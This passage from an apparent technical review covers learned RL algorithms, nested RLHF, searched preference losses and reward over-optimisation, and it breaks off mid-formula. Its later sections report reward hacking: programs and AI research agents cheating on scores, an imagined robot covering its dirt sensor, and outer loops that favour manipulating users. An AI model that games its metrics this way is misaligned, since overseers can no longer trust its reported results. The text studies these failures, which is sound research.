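In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson had language models write complete training procedures but barred them from using actor-critic methods, temporal-difference learning or bootstrapping. Over ten generations, the models rewrote parts of promising programs or combined two of them. The researchers scored each program by training 25 agents with it, five on each of five tasks.

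The two best programs came from GPT-5.2. CG-FPD learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. DF-CWP-CP improves the policy by differentiating through short runs simulated with a similar model. The table gives their scores on five tasks not used in the search.

| Task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
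| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

These scores overstate performance because they come from the best policy at any point in training, after further tuning of the programs' internal settings. Many agents got worse again before training ended.

Because the code is readable, Sygkounas and colleagues could examine what the programs do, and they concluded that the programs combine known mechanisms in new ways but contain no fundamentally new form of update. They could also change one part at a time. Adding a learned value at the end of CG-FPD's plans made its runs more consistent but lowered its best score on all three tasks they reported (for example, from 241 to 195 on Lunar Lander). It is still not obvious from the code why CG-FPD scores 2.6 times as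 much as PPO on Swimmer but half as much on Walker2d.

Li and colleagues' RLDiscover searched for a separate program for each task, so its 26 improvements do not by themselves show transfer, although some of the programs also worked on unseen tasks. The similarities between the programs are more informative. Nearly all the winning versions of SAC shared a kind of critic loss that also appeared in all five winning versions of PPO. Separate searches kept finding this kind of loss, so it is probably useful beyond any one task.

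### Disco103 beside a learning partner

Disco103 was learned in environments with a single learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li paired a Disco103 agent with a partner that was also learning, so the effects of the agent's actions changed as the partner learned. Their main baseline was MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In most experiments they compared 12 matched pairs of runs per task, and they tested the trained agents with their own partners and with ten unfamiliar ones.

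In a first test on three simple team tasks, Disco103 scored below MAPPO in all 24 comparisons. Its team scores could also be misleading. In a navigation task where each agent must reach its own goal, the team's return rose by 1.07 after 131,000 steps. But when Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with its untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than before training. The gain had come from the partner's learning and from behavior that worked only between the two trained agents.

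Longer training improved the results. The table shows navigation after 1.05 million steps, and the cooking game Overcooked after 262,000.

| Test | Measure | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, own partner | Return | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Navigation, own partner | Episodes completed | 67.7% | 94.5% |
| Navigation, new partners | Gain in return from training | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Navigation, new partners | Episodes completed | 46.1% | 95.0% |
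| Overcooked, own partner | Return | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Overcooked, new partners | Return before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Overcooked, new partners | Return after training | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Luo and Li emphasise that Disco103 overtook MAPPO on return in navigation. But its agents completed far fewer episodes. An episode is complete only when both agents are at their goals at the same time, and Disco103's agents had apparently learned to stay close to the goals without both reaching them.

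In Overcooked, both Disco103 and MAPPO agents played worse with new partners after training than before it. Disco103 lost less, so it scored over three times as much as MAPPO with new partners, the result Luo and Li highlight. MAPPO agents had learned routines that suited their own partner, and they spent 28 per cent of the time colliding with or blocking new ones, compared with 13 per cent for Disco103. Disco103 had learned much less about the game, scoring only 2.8 with its own partner, so it had fewer habits that could get in a competent partner's way.

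Disco103 depended more than MAPPO did on a partner that responded to it. In a flocking task, one agent can shelter the other from the wind. When the partner learned from a separate copy of the task, Disco103's average return during training fell from about 0.3 to between −0.17 and −0.49, depending on the strength of the sheltering effect. MAPPO's return hardly changed and was higher than Disco103's in every condition.

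Even the longest of these runs was much shorter than DiscoRL's shortest lifetimes, which lasted 20 million steps, so the experiments show only how Disco103 performs early in training. Luo and Li also tried adapting the rule to team tasks with 512 further outer updates. In Overcooked with new partners, the best of the adapted versions gained 0.21 and the original rule gained 0.38, a difference well within the uncertainty.

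### Variety, structure and simplicity

The random grid worlds of Jackson and colleagues provide the best evidence that variety improves transfer, because only the number of training tasks changed. But the success of the five hand-designed grids shows that the number of tasks matters less than which learning problems they contain. GREMLIN's results also fit this, since its 16 games were enough for it to perform well on similar games but not on tasks with longer episodes and rarer rewards.

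Built-in structure better explains why a drift function discovered on one game or one robot works on many others, since training on a single task provides no variety. LPO's network, like MetaGenRL's loss, cannot store facts about a particular game, and the rest of the algorithm already works on many tasks. Learning only the drift function also limits how much the outer loop can improve the algorithm. DiscoRL's broader search produced larger gains but used much more compute.

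The evidence that simplicity helps rules transfer is weaker. Goldie and colleagues found little benefit from turning a neural rule into a formula, which should have helped if simplicity itself improved transfer. Copying a rule into a smaller network was also less reliable than copying it into one of the same size. The language model's best rules were simple, but they were also close to PPO, gradient descent or Adam. CG-FPD is readable but not close to any of these, and its results on new tasks were uneven. Similarity to a well-tested algorithm therefore seems to matter more than simplicity.

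None of these studies varied all three factors independently. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates algorithm-discovery problems with separate training and hidden test tasks, which could make such comparisons easier. But test tasks are hard to keep hidden. In one *DiscoGen* experiment, an automated system improved the instructions given to a language model that was designing a reinforcement learning algorithm. The training games were Breakout and Freeway, but the improved instructions included a score on the test game Asterix. Results on Asterix had therefore influenced the instructions, so a fair test would need a different game.

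## Learning the reward in language-model training

Developers already train language models on learned rewards. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) as the dominant approach to alignment. In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally train the language model on the learned reward. The reward model $r_\eta$ assigns a probability of $\sigma(r_\eta(y_0)-r_\eta(y_1))$ to a person preferring response $y_0$ to $y_1$, and developers fit it by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices.

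This procedure has an inner loop but no outer loop. Developers fit the reward model and then freeze it. If the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, no gradient updates $\eta$ in response. Some versions collect new comparisons of the trained model's responses and refit the reward model, which corrects some of its errors. But each refit treats the responses as fixed, even though they depend on the reward used in training.

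### RLHF as a nested problem

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, gave what they believe is the first nested formulation of RLHF. Let $\theta^*(\eta)$ be the policy that results from training on the reward $r_\eta$. Two stretches of this policy's behaviour go to a person, who makes a choice $c$. The outer objective is the expected log-probability that the reward model gives to that choice, and its gradient has two parts:

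$$\nabla_\eta G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta\log P_\eta(c)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log P_\eta(c)\sum_t\nabla_\eta\log\pi_{\theta^*(\eta)}(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The first part is ordinary reward-model fitting. The second, which RLHF leaves out, accounts for how the reward affects the behaviour that people compare. The sum covers the actions in both stretches of behaviour. PARL calculates it by implicit differentiation, which requires an inverse Hessian.

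This outer objective measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices, not how good the behaviour is. Suppose an agent can give response A or B, and people always prefer A. If the reward for A is higher by $\Delta$ and the agent also receives a bonus for randomness, with weight 1, it gives A with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. When both sampled responses are the same, the person chooses between them at random, so the choice is unpredictable. The outer objective therefore favours an agent that sometimes gives B, because this produces comparisons with a predictable winner. It is highest when $\Delta$ is about 1.2 and the agent gives the worse response 23 per cent of the time. Ordinary fitting to fixed comparisons of A and B would keep raising $\Delta$. PARL's general form allows other outer objectives, so a designer could avoid this problem by scoring the behaviour directly.

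Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated walking robot and on simulated robot arms that open a door or press a button. A program that knew the true reward made the choices, including some deliberate mistakes. Over five runs per task, the algorithm approached the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples than existing preference-based methods. The researchers measured performance by the true reward, so the gain was in the tasks themselves and not only in predicting choices. They did not test a language model.

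### A single-loop algorithm

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Hessian with a penalty method, which compares policies trained with and without a small weight on the outer objective. The algorithm lets each policy take one action, then updates the value estimates, the policies and the reward together, rather than training both policies almost to completion before each reward update. The reward changes most slowly so that the policies can keep up with it.

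Both policies also receive a bonus for randomness, which makes the inner problem easier to solve but changes its solution. Zeng and colleagues shrink the bonus towards zero during training and prove that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of the original outer objective is zero. After $k$ steps, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is at most of order $k^{-1/10}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making this bound ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many samples. With a fixed bonus, it takes only a thousand times as many, but the algorithm solves a slightly different problem.

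Like Saxena and colleagues' proof, this one assumes an invertible Hessian. That assumption cannot hold for the softmax tables in the theorem, because adding the same number to every action's preference in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one preference per state would remove this flat direction.

The first experiment shows the effect of the missing part of the gradient, which accounts for how the reward changes the policy. The outer loop places a goal in a 10-by-10 grid, and the agent's reward falls with its squared distance from the goal. The outer objective favours a goal near the centre but gives more weight to a policy that moves down and right. An update without the missing part would move the goal to the centre. The full algorithm moved it to the bottom-right corner, the best position. Versions with a fixed bonus for randomness found worse solutions.

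In the second experiment, a language model learned to write happy tweets. Both the language model and the reward model were small four-layer transformers. A rule-based sentiment analyser replaced human judges, and the tweet it scored as happier counted as the preferred one. The nested algorithm produced tweets with higher sentiment scores than standard RLHF, and also outperformed a method that alternated between the two models but omitted the gradient term. Zeng and colleagues report these results only as a plot. They also removed the bonus for randomness, so the theorem does not cover this experiment. A high sentiment score also does not show that the tweets were readable.

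### Maximum likelihood as the outer objective

Language models first learn by *maximum likelihood*, which adjusts a model to make its training data as probable as possible. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same criterion to learn a reward. The inner loop trains a model by policy gradient to produce outputs close to those in the data, and the outer loop chooses the reward that makes the data most probable under the trained model.

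In a simple case, the data have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the model produces outputs $\hat y$ with mean $m$ and variance $b$, both Gaussian. The reward is $-u(\hat y-y)^2$, where $y$ is the recorded output, and the model receives a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$. Apart from a constant, the inner objective is

$$-u\big[(m-\mu)^2+b+s^2\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\log b$$

The best mean is $\mu$ for any positive $u$, and the best variance is $\lambda/(2u)$. The data are most probable when this variance equals $s^2$, so the optimal reward has $u=\lambda/(2s^2)$, which is a smaller penalty on errors when the data are noisier. Benechehab and colleagues prove the general version, in which the inverse of the data's covariance matrix replaces $1/s^2$. Any reward of this form gives the right mean, so the learned reward here controls only how spread out the model's predictions are.

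They tested the method on predicting the movements of the simulated robot HalfCheetah, using three datasets. Lower is better for both measures.

| Training method | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.25–5.39 | 0.47–0.73 |
| Policy gradient, plain squared distance | 1.74–2.41 | 4.20–7.96 |
| Policy gradient, learned reward | 1.76–2.31 | 2.08–2.32 |

Likelihood was the outer objective. The learned reward greatly improved it over plain distance, but direct maximum-likelihood training did much better. The learned reward's advantage in squared error comes almost entirely from using policy gradient with a distance reward, since plain distance did about as well. On two classification datasets, a reward set by a formula based on the theory reached 82.0 and 52.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.8 and 48.6 per cent for maximum likelihood. Benechehab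 and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Learned preference losses

*Direct preference optimisation* trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, it calculates

$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. A positive $\rho$ means that training has shifted probability towards the preferred response. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, where $\beta$ is a setting, but other functions of $\beta\rho$ can also work.

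Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose such functions as code. They used each valid proposal to fine-tune a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, then scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. GPT-4 received the score before making its next proposal. After about 100 proposals, the researchers tested the best functions on other tasks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's response over GPT-4's.

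| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| The same, publicly released model | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2% | 10.7% |

DBAQL scored highest on the outer objective but did worse than direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval. Its lead on MT-Bench was only 0.09 points, and two models trained with the same standard loss differed by 0.08, so the search may have selected partly for luck. Lu and colleagues named LRML *DiscoPOP* because it did well across the additional tasks, so those tasks are not a fully independent test of it. LRML's length-adjusted win rate was almost the same as that of the publicly released model.

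DiscoPOP blends two standard losses. With $z=\beta\rho$, it is

$$f(z)=\big(1-\sigma(z/0.05)\big)\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(z/0.05)\,e^{-z}$$

At the start of training, $z$ is zero and the slope of $f$ is about $+0.78$. Gradient descent on a single pair would therefore make the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one, until $z$ settled in a dip in the loss at about $-0.12$. Other pairs and random variation can carry $z$ past the hump in the loss, after which training moves it in the intended direction. Lu and colleagues also noticed the unusual gradient and suggest that it may act as a curriculum or add useful randomness. But it can also cause failures. The search had used only $\beta=0.05$, and in a test on writing positive film reviews, a model trained with $\beta=0.01$ wrote mostly negative ones, probably because it was stuck in the dip. Training also failed to converge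 when $\beta$ was 2.5 or more.

Later work searches for losses in other settings. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) learns a loss on simulated robots and transfers it to language models. *AutoPref* (2026) has a language model write preference losses for combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among many.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, extended the search from preference losses to whole reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. They started from GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro proposed 63 variants, and the researchers used each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 5,000 problems. The best variant raised the weighted average score on six benchmarks from 47.8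 to 52.5.

On one of these benchmarks, the 30-problem AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent. These five extra problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained in the weighted average. The search also used this average to choose which algorithms to develop further, so the final score does not measure performance on unseen benchmarks.

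### Rewards tuned by the trained model's score

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, apply the full nested scheme to language-model rewards. In their method, DERL, a proposer model with 0.5 billion parameters writes a reward formula that combines a few hand-written checks. For a household game called ALFWorld, these are success at the task and the average quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of an episode. One formula was

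$$g_1+g_2\cdot\frac{g_3}{2}-\frac{g_4}{3}$$

where $g_1$ is success and the others are the three averages. Each formula trains a separate language model, and that model's success rate on validation tasks becomes the proposer's reward. The proposer learns from these scores by policy gradient, much as in Pappalardo and colleagues' black-box method.

The table gives success rates, averaged over four runs, for models with 1.5 billion parameters. ScienceWorld is a text game with school science tasks. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for the agent's steps.

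| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Equal average of the checks | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, new formula each round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

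DERL and the equal average use the same checks, so the large difference between them on new kinds of ALFWorld task comes from how DERL combines the checks. Changing the formula between rounds helped a lot on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but very little on new ones.

DERL brought smaller gains in mathematics, where checking the final answer already gives a reliable reward. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on the MATH problem set, scored 60.9 per cent on its test problems when trained with DERL and 59.1 per cent when trained with the answer check alone. Averaging in checks for formatting lowered the score to 54.9 per cent.

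Cheng and colleagues also compared DERL with two other searches that used the same budget, one with formulas from GPT-4o and one with random formulas. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final models scored 79.2 per cent with DERL, 77.2 per cent with GPT-4o's formulas, 76.5 per cent with random formulas and 75.8 per cent with the answer check alone. When the researchers reversed one check so that it penalised correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

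DERL's search takes a lot of compute. With eight formulas at each of 16 steps, the single-formula version needs 128 training runs, each with 40 passes through the data, to find a reward for ALFWorld. The final model then trains for 100 passes. In the main comparison, DERL's final model gets no more training than the baselines, but this does not include the training runs used in the search.

### Rubrics that change during training

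Many recent methods reward a language model according to a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of scores on these criteria. An outer loop could learn the weights, but the methods that adapt rubrics mostly use other signals.

*MetaRubric* (2026) comes closest. Its inner loop trains the language model with a fixed rubric. Its outer loop then clarifies ambiguous wording and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails. These changes respond to the trained model's behaviour, but the extra weight may not help, because the model may be unable to meet a criterion or the judge may apply it badly.

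*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the language model so that the rubrics continue to distinguish good responses from bad ones as the model improves. *EvoLM* (2026) uses a single model, Qwen3-8B, both to generate rubrics and to write responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) tests finished rubrics by using them to train models with 3 to 7 billion parameters through reinforcement learning. Its rubrics produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric generators.

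### Model sizes and use by leading laboratories

In these studies, the largest language model trained with a reward or loss found by searching over training outcomes is the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model used to find DiscoPOP. DeepSeek-V3, one of the large models that Srivastava and Aggarwal list, has 671 billion parameters. Each trial in such a search requires a fine-tuning run, so the compute needed rises steeply with model size.

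The researchers who developed the nested methods and the loss searches work mainly at universities and at companies such as Sakana AI, JPMorgan and Huawei. None of them describes a leading AI laboratory using these methods to train a released model. This is weak evidence that the laboratories don't use them. Leading laboratories publish few details about how they train their models.

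## Over-optimisation of the outer objective

When Lu and colleagues searched for preference losses, the loss that scored highest on the benchmark guiding the search did worse than the standard loss on another benchmark. This may be a mild case of *over-optimisation*: pushing a measured score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Goodhart's law describes the same problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy, Keith Hoskin reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

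In a system with two loops, the agent can exploit errors in the learned reward, and the outer loop can exploit errors in the outer objective.

### Which errors the outer loop corrects

One learned reward described earlier made a deeper planner move back and forth between two cells and almost never eat. If the outer loop were training that planner, this behaviour would cut the planner's objective reward to almost nothing, and the outer loop would adjust the learned reward to prevent it, without anyone having to notice the fault. Standard RLHF lacks this correction because its reward model is frozen.

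The correction covers only the agents and tasks used in training. An outer loop would have received no signal to correct the error that Michaud and colleagues found with made-up scenes, because those scenes never occurred in the game and so never affected an agent's score.

Errors in the outer objective are different because exploiting them raises the score. The outer loop therefore strengthens the behaviour that exploits them.

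| Error in the outer objective | What the outer loop favours | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training tasks | Rewards that encode accidents of those tasks | More tasks |
| Noisy scores | Rewards whose agents were lucky | More evaluations of each reward |
| Short horizon | Rewards that pay off early | Longer evaluations |
| A metric that differs from what the designer wants | Rewards that raise only the metric | A different metric |

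The outer loop cannot correct a wrong metric because the scores it receives contain no information about what the designer wants. If two designers score a cleaning robot with the same dirt sensor, one may want clean floors while the other only wants the sensor to register clean floors. Their outer loops receive the same scores and compute the same gradients, so they produce the same learned reward.

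In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this for language models trained on the verdicts of a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. No one can tell from a complete record of the responses, verdicts, model parameters and gradients whether the verifier has accepted any wrong responses, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. They also prove that no correction based on this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The theorems concern a single loop, but the same reasoning applies to an outer loop whose only information about success is its score.

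### Choosing the best of 1,000 rewards

Noise alone can make a learned reward look much better than it is. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 candidate rewards. Each has a true value $v$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The test adds independent noise $\epsilon$ with the same distribution, so the measured score $m=v+\epsilon$ has variance 2.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The measured scores are more spread out by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the winner's score averages about 4.6. Its expected true value is

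$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid m]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon)}\,m=\frac{m}{2}$$

or about 2.3. Value and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score.

| Candidates | Winner's measured score | Winner's true value | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
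| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A larger search widens the gap between the measured score and the true value, but it still finds better rewards. Testing each candidate four times raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 2.9 and lowers its measured score to 3.6. The calculation applies directly to any outer loop that picks the best of many candidates. A meta-gradient changes a reward step by step instead of choosing from a list, but it can also move towards rewards that scored well by chance in the sampled lifetimes.

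The result is this mild only because extreme errors are rare in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors with a thicker tail, where very large errors are more common. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors, and choosing a higher score can even lead to a lower true value. As a rough rule for such cases, if the correlation between the score and the true value is $\rho$, narrowing the choice to less than the top fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14 per cent. Safely choosing the best of 1,000 by this rule would require a correlation of about 0.9999995.

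El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and give an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. In this example, the expected true value falls to its minimum as the score increases without limit.

### A sensor that the robot can cover

A faulty metric can create this kind of dependence. Suppose the outer objective for a cleaning robot is the number of minutes its sensor detects no dirt. The robot can cover the sensor by pushing it against a cushion. The error is then largest when the robot does no cleaning.

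The designer first writes a reward by hand, giving the robot one point for each piece of dirt it picks up. The robot cannot put dirt back, and covering the sensor earns nothing, so the robot learns to clean. The designer may never have thought about cushions, in which case the reward steers the robot away from the fault by accident.

An outer loop tunes the reward to raise the sensor score. Suppose that, over a lifetime of 1,000 minutes, agents trained on the hand-written reward score an average of 600 clean minutes, and agents trained on a reward for touching cushions average 700, because covering the sensor is easier to learn. Suppose also that scores vary between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 250. If the outer loop compares the two rewards on one lifetime each, it chooses the cushion reward about 61 per cent of the time. With 100 lifetimes each, it does so 99.8 per cent of the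 time, because more data averages out the noise that sometimes led it to choose the hand-written reward. Adding rooms to the task distribution does not help either, as long as they contain cushions.

### Short-sighted learners inside an outer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed in experiments that an outer loop can bring out behaviour that the inner learner would not show on its own. They studied learners that can improve their future scores by changing the data that they will receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. A recommender that optimises only its present score has no incentive to change its readers.

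The main outer loop was *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Performance was measured in the same way with and without the outer loop.

One test was a prediction problem with two random targets, both with mean zero. The best prediction for the current step is zero for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes the variation in the other at the next step. This raises the current squared error by at least 0.25 on average but makes the next prediction easier.

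The other test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages $-0.5$. The agents learned by policy gradient with a discount factor of 0, so they were supposed to ignore the next round and defect. Cooperation counted as failure because it meant the agent was giving up present reward to change its future situation.

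Learners without an outer loop almost never failed either test. With population-based training, they often failed when the population was large and the interval between copies was short. (The populations in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners.) Krueger and colleagues expected population size and interval to have these effects, because a large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that benefits from changing its future, and frequent copying spreads it.

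They identified two causes. An outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps can see the delayed benefit of cooperation. With a policy gradient as the outer loop, agents cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1. Population-based training produced cooperation even when $T$ was 1, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is earning the benefit. Defectors also displace each other. A new defector scores well, so population-based training copies it over another agent. In the next round, the copy benefits from the replaced agent's earlier cooperation, while the original suffers from its own defection and may be replaced by the copy.

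Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. Q-learning agents without one mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers chose a particular starting state and memory.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased users' interest in that type, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, in 20 matched trials, with accuracy as the score. The outer loop made accuracy rise faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below.

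As a remedy, the researchers proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward now then helps whichever learner comes next, and gains no advantage in the outer loop's comparison. In both simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and an interval of 1. In the recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies develop different user populations, which need different recommendations.

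These results concern outer loops directly, but the outer loop copied the learners' network weights and did not learn a reward. It could therefore select a behaviour without first finding a reward that taught it. A learned reward could have a similar effect, for instance by rewarding cooperation. The experiments also show that correcting short-horizon bias has a drawback, because a longer outer horizon gives credit for delayed benefits, including those the designer did not want the agent to pursue.

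### Evidence from other outer loops

Cheng and colleagues checked whether their reward proposer was overfitting the validation tasks used to score it. On ALFWorld and two sets of mathematics problems, average performance on validation and test tasks rose together during the outer loop, so the learned formulas were not just exploiting quirks of the validation tasks. However, the validation and test tasks used the same kind of success check, so the comparison could not reveal an error in that check.

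Searches over programs often exploit such errors. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly modifies programs, and the system keeps those that score well. Its developers had collected common ways of cheating, and an automated critic looked for them before each search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that cheating programs were still common. Users often ran a short search, found out how the programs were cheating, and changed the score before trying again.

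An outer loop can also reduce cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer loop rewrote the code that organises an AI agent's work, using a different signal from the one the agent itself was optimising. The researchers then tested the agents on speeding up programs for graphics processors, in 38 cases unlike the tasks used for selection. The original agent cheated in 55 per cent of cases, an intermediate version in 39 per cent and a later version in 32 per cent. A human-designed agent cheated in 39 per cent, only about three cases more than the later version. The experiment does not show which rewrites reduced cheating.

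### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from systems without an outer loop. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model as the true objective, so that they could measure it without paying human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and then optimised language models against these smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

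Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained language model and the original. The gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, which differ between the two methods. The first formula describes sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and its peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The second describes reinforcement learning, with a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

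Gao and colleagues' paper also contains the formula for the 1,000 candidates. They point out that independent normal noise cannot explain their results, because the true value would then keep rising with the score. They attribute the fall in true value mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the data, but a model that keeps lengthening its answers eventually makes them worse.

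The experiments directly measure what happens when an agent exploits a frozen reward model. They apply to an outer objective by analogy, where the outer score replaces the small model's score and the designer's wishes replace the gold score. The formulas may not carry over, since even the two optimisation methods in the paper followed different ones. The paper also leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want.

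*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a measured reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction across it. If the measured and true rewards point in roughly similar directions, moving in the direction of the measured reward increases both at first. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn to follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

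The same thing happens to a robot with three hours for chores. Cleaning a room takes two hours and emptying a bin takes one. The designer wants clean rooms, but the score counts rooms and bins equally. If the robot starts from no work and follows the gradient of the score, it increases rooms and bins at the same rate. Once this work fills the three hours, the robot cleans one room and empties one bin, for a score of 2. It can then raise the score only by moving time from rooms to bins, so it ends with three empty bins, no clean rooms and a score of 3.

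Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments with many small environments and pairs of true and measured rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the measured reward. The agents optimised a fixed reward, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often outer loops fail.

### Random and exploitable errors

More recent studies of language models show that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever else the answer contains. A model with accuracy $p$ then has an expected score of

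$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$$

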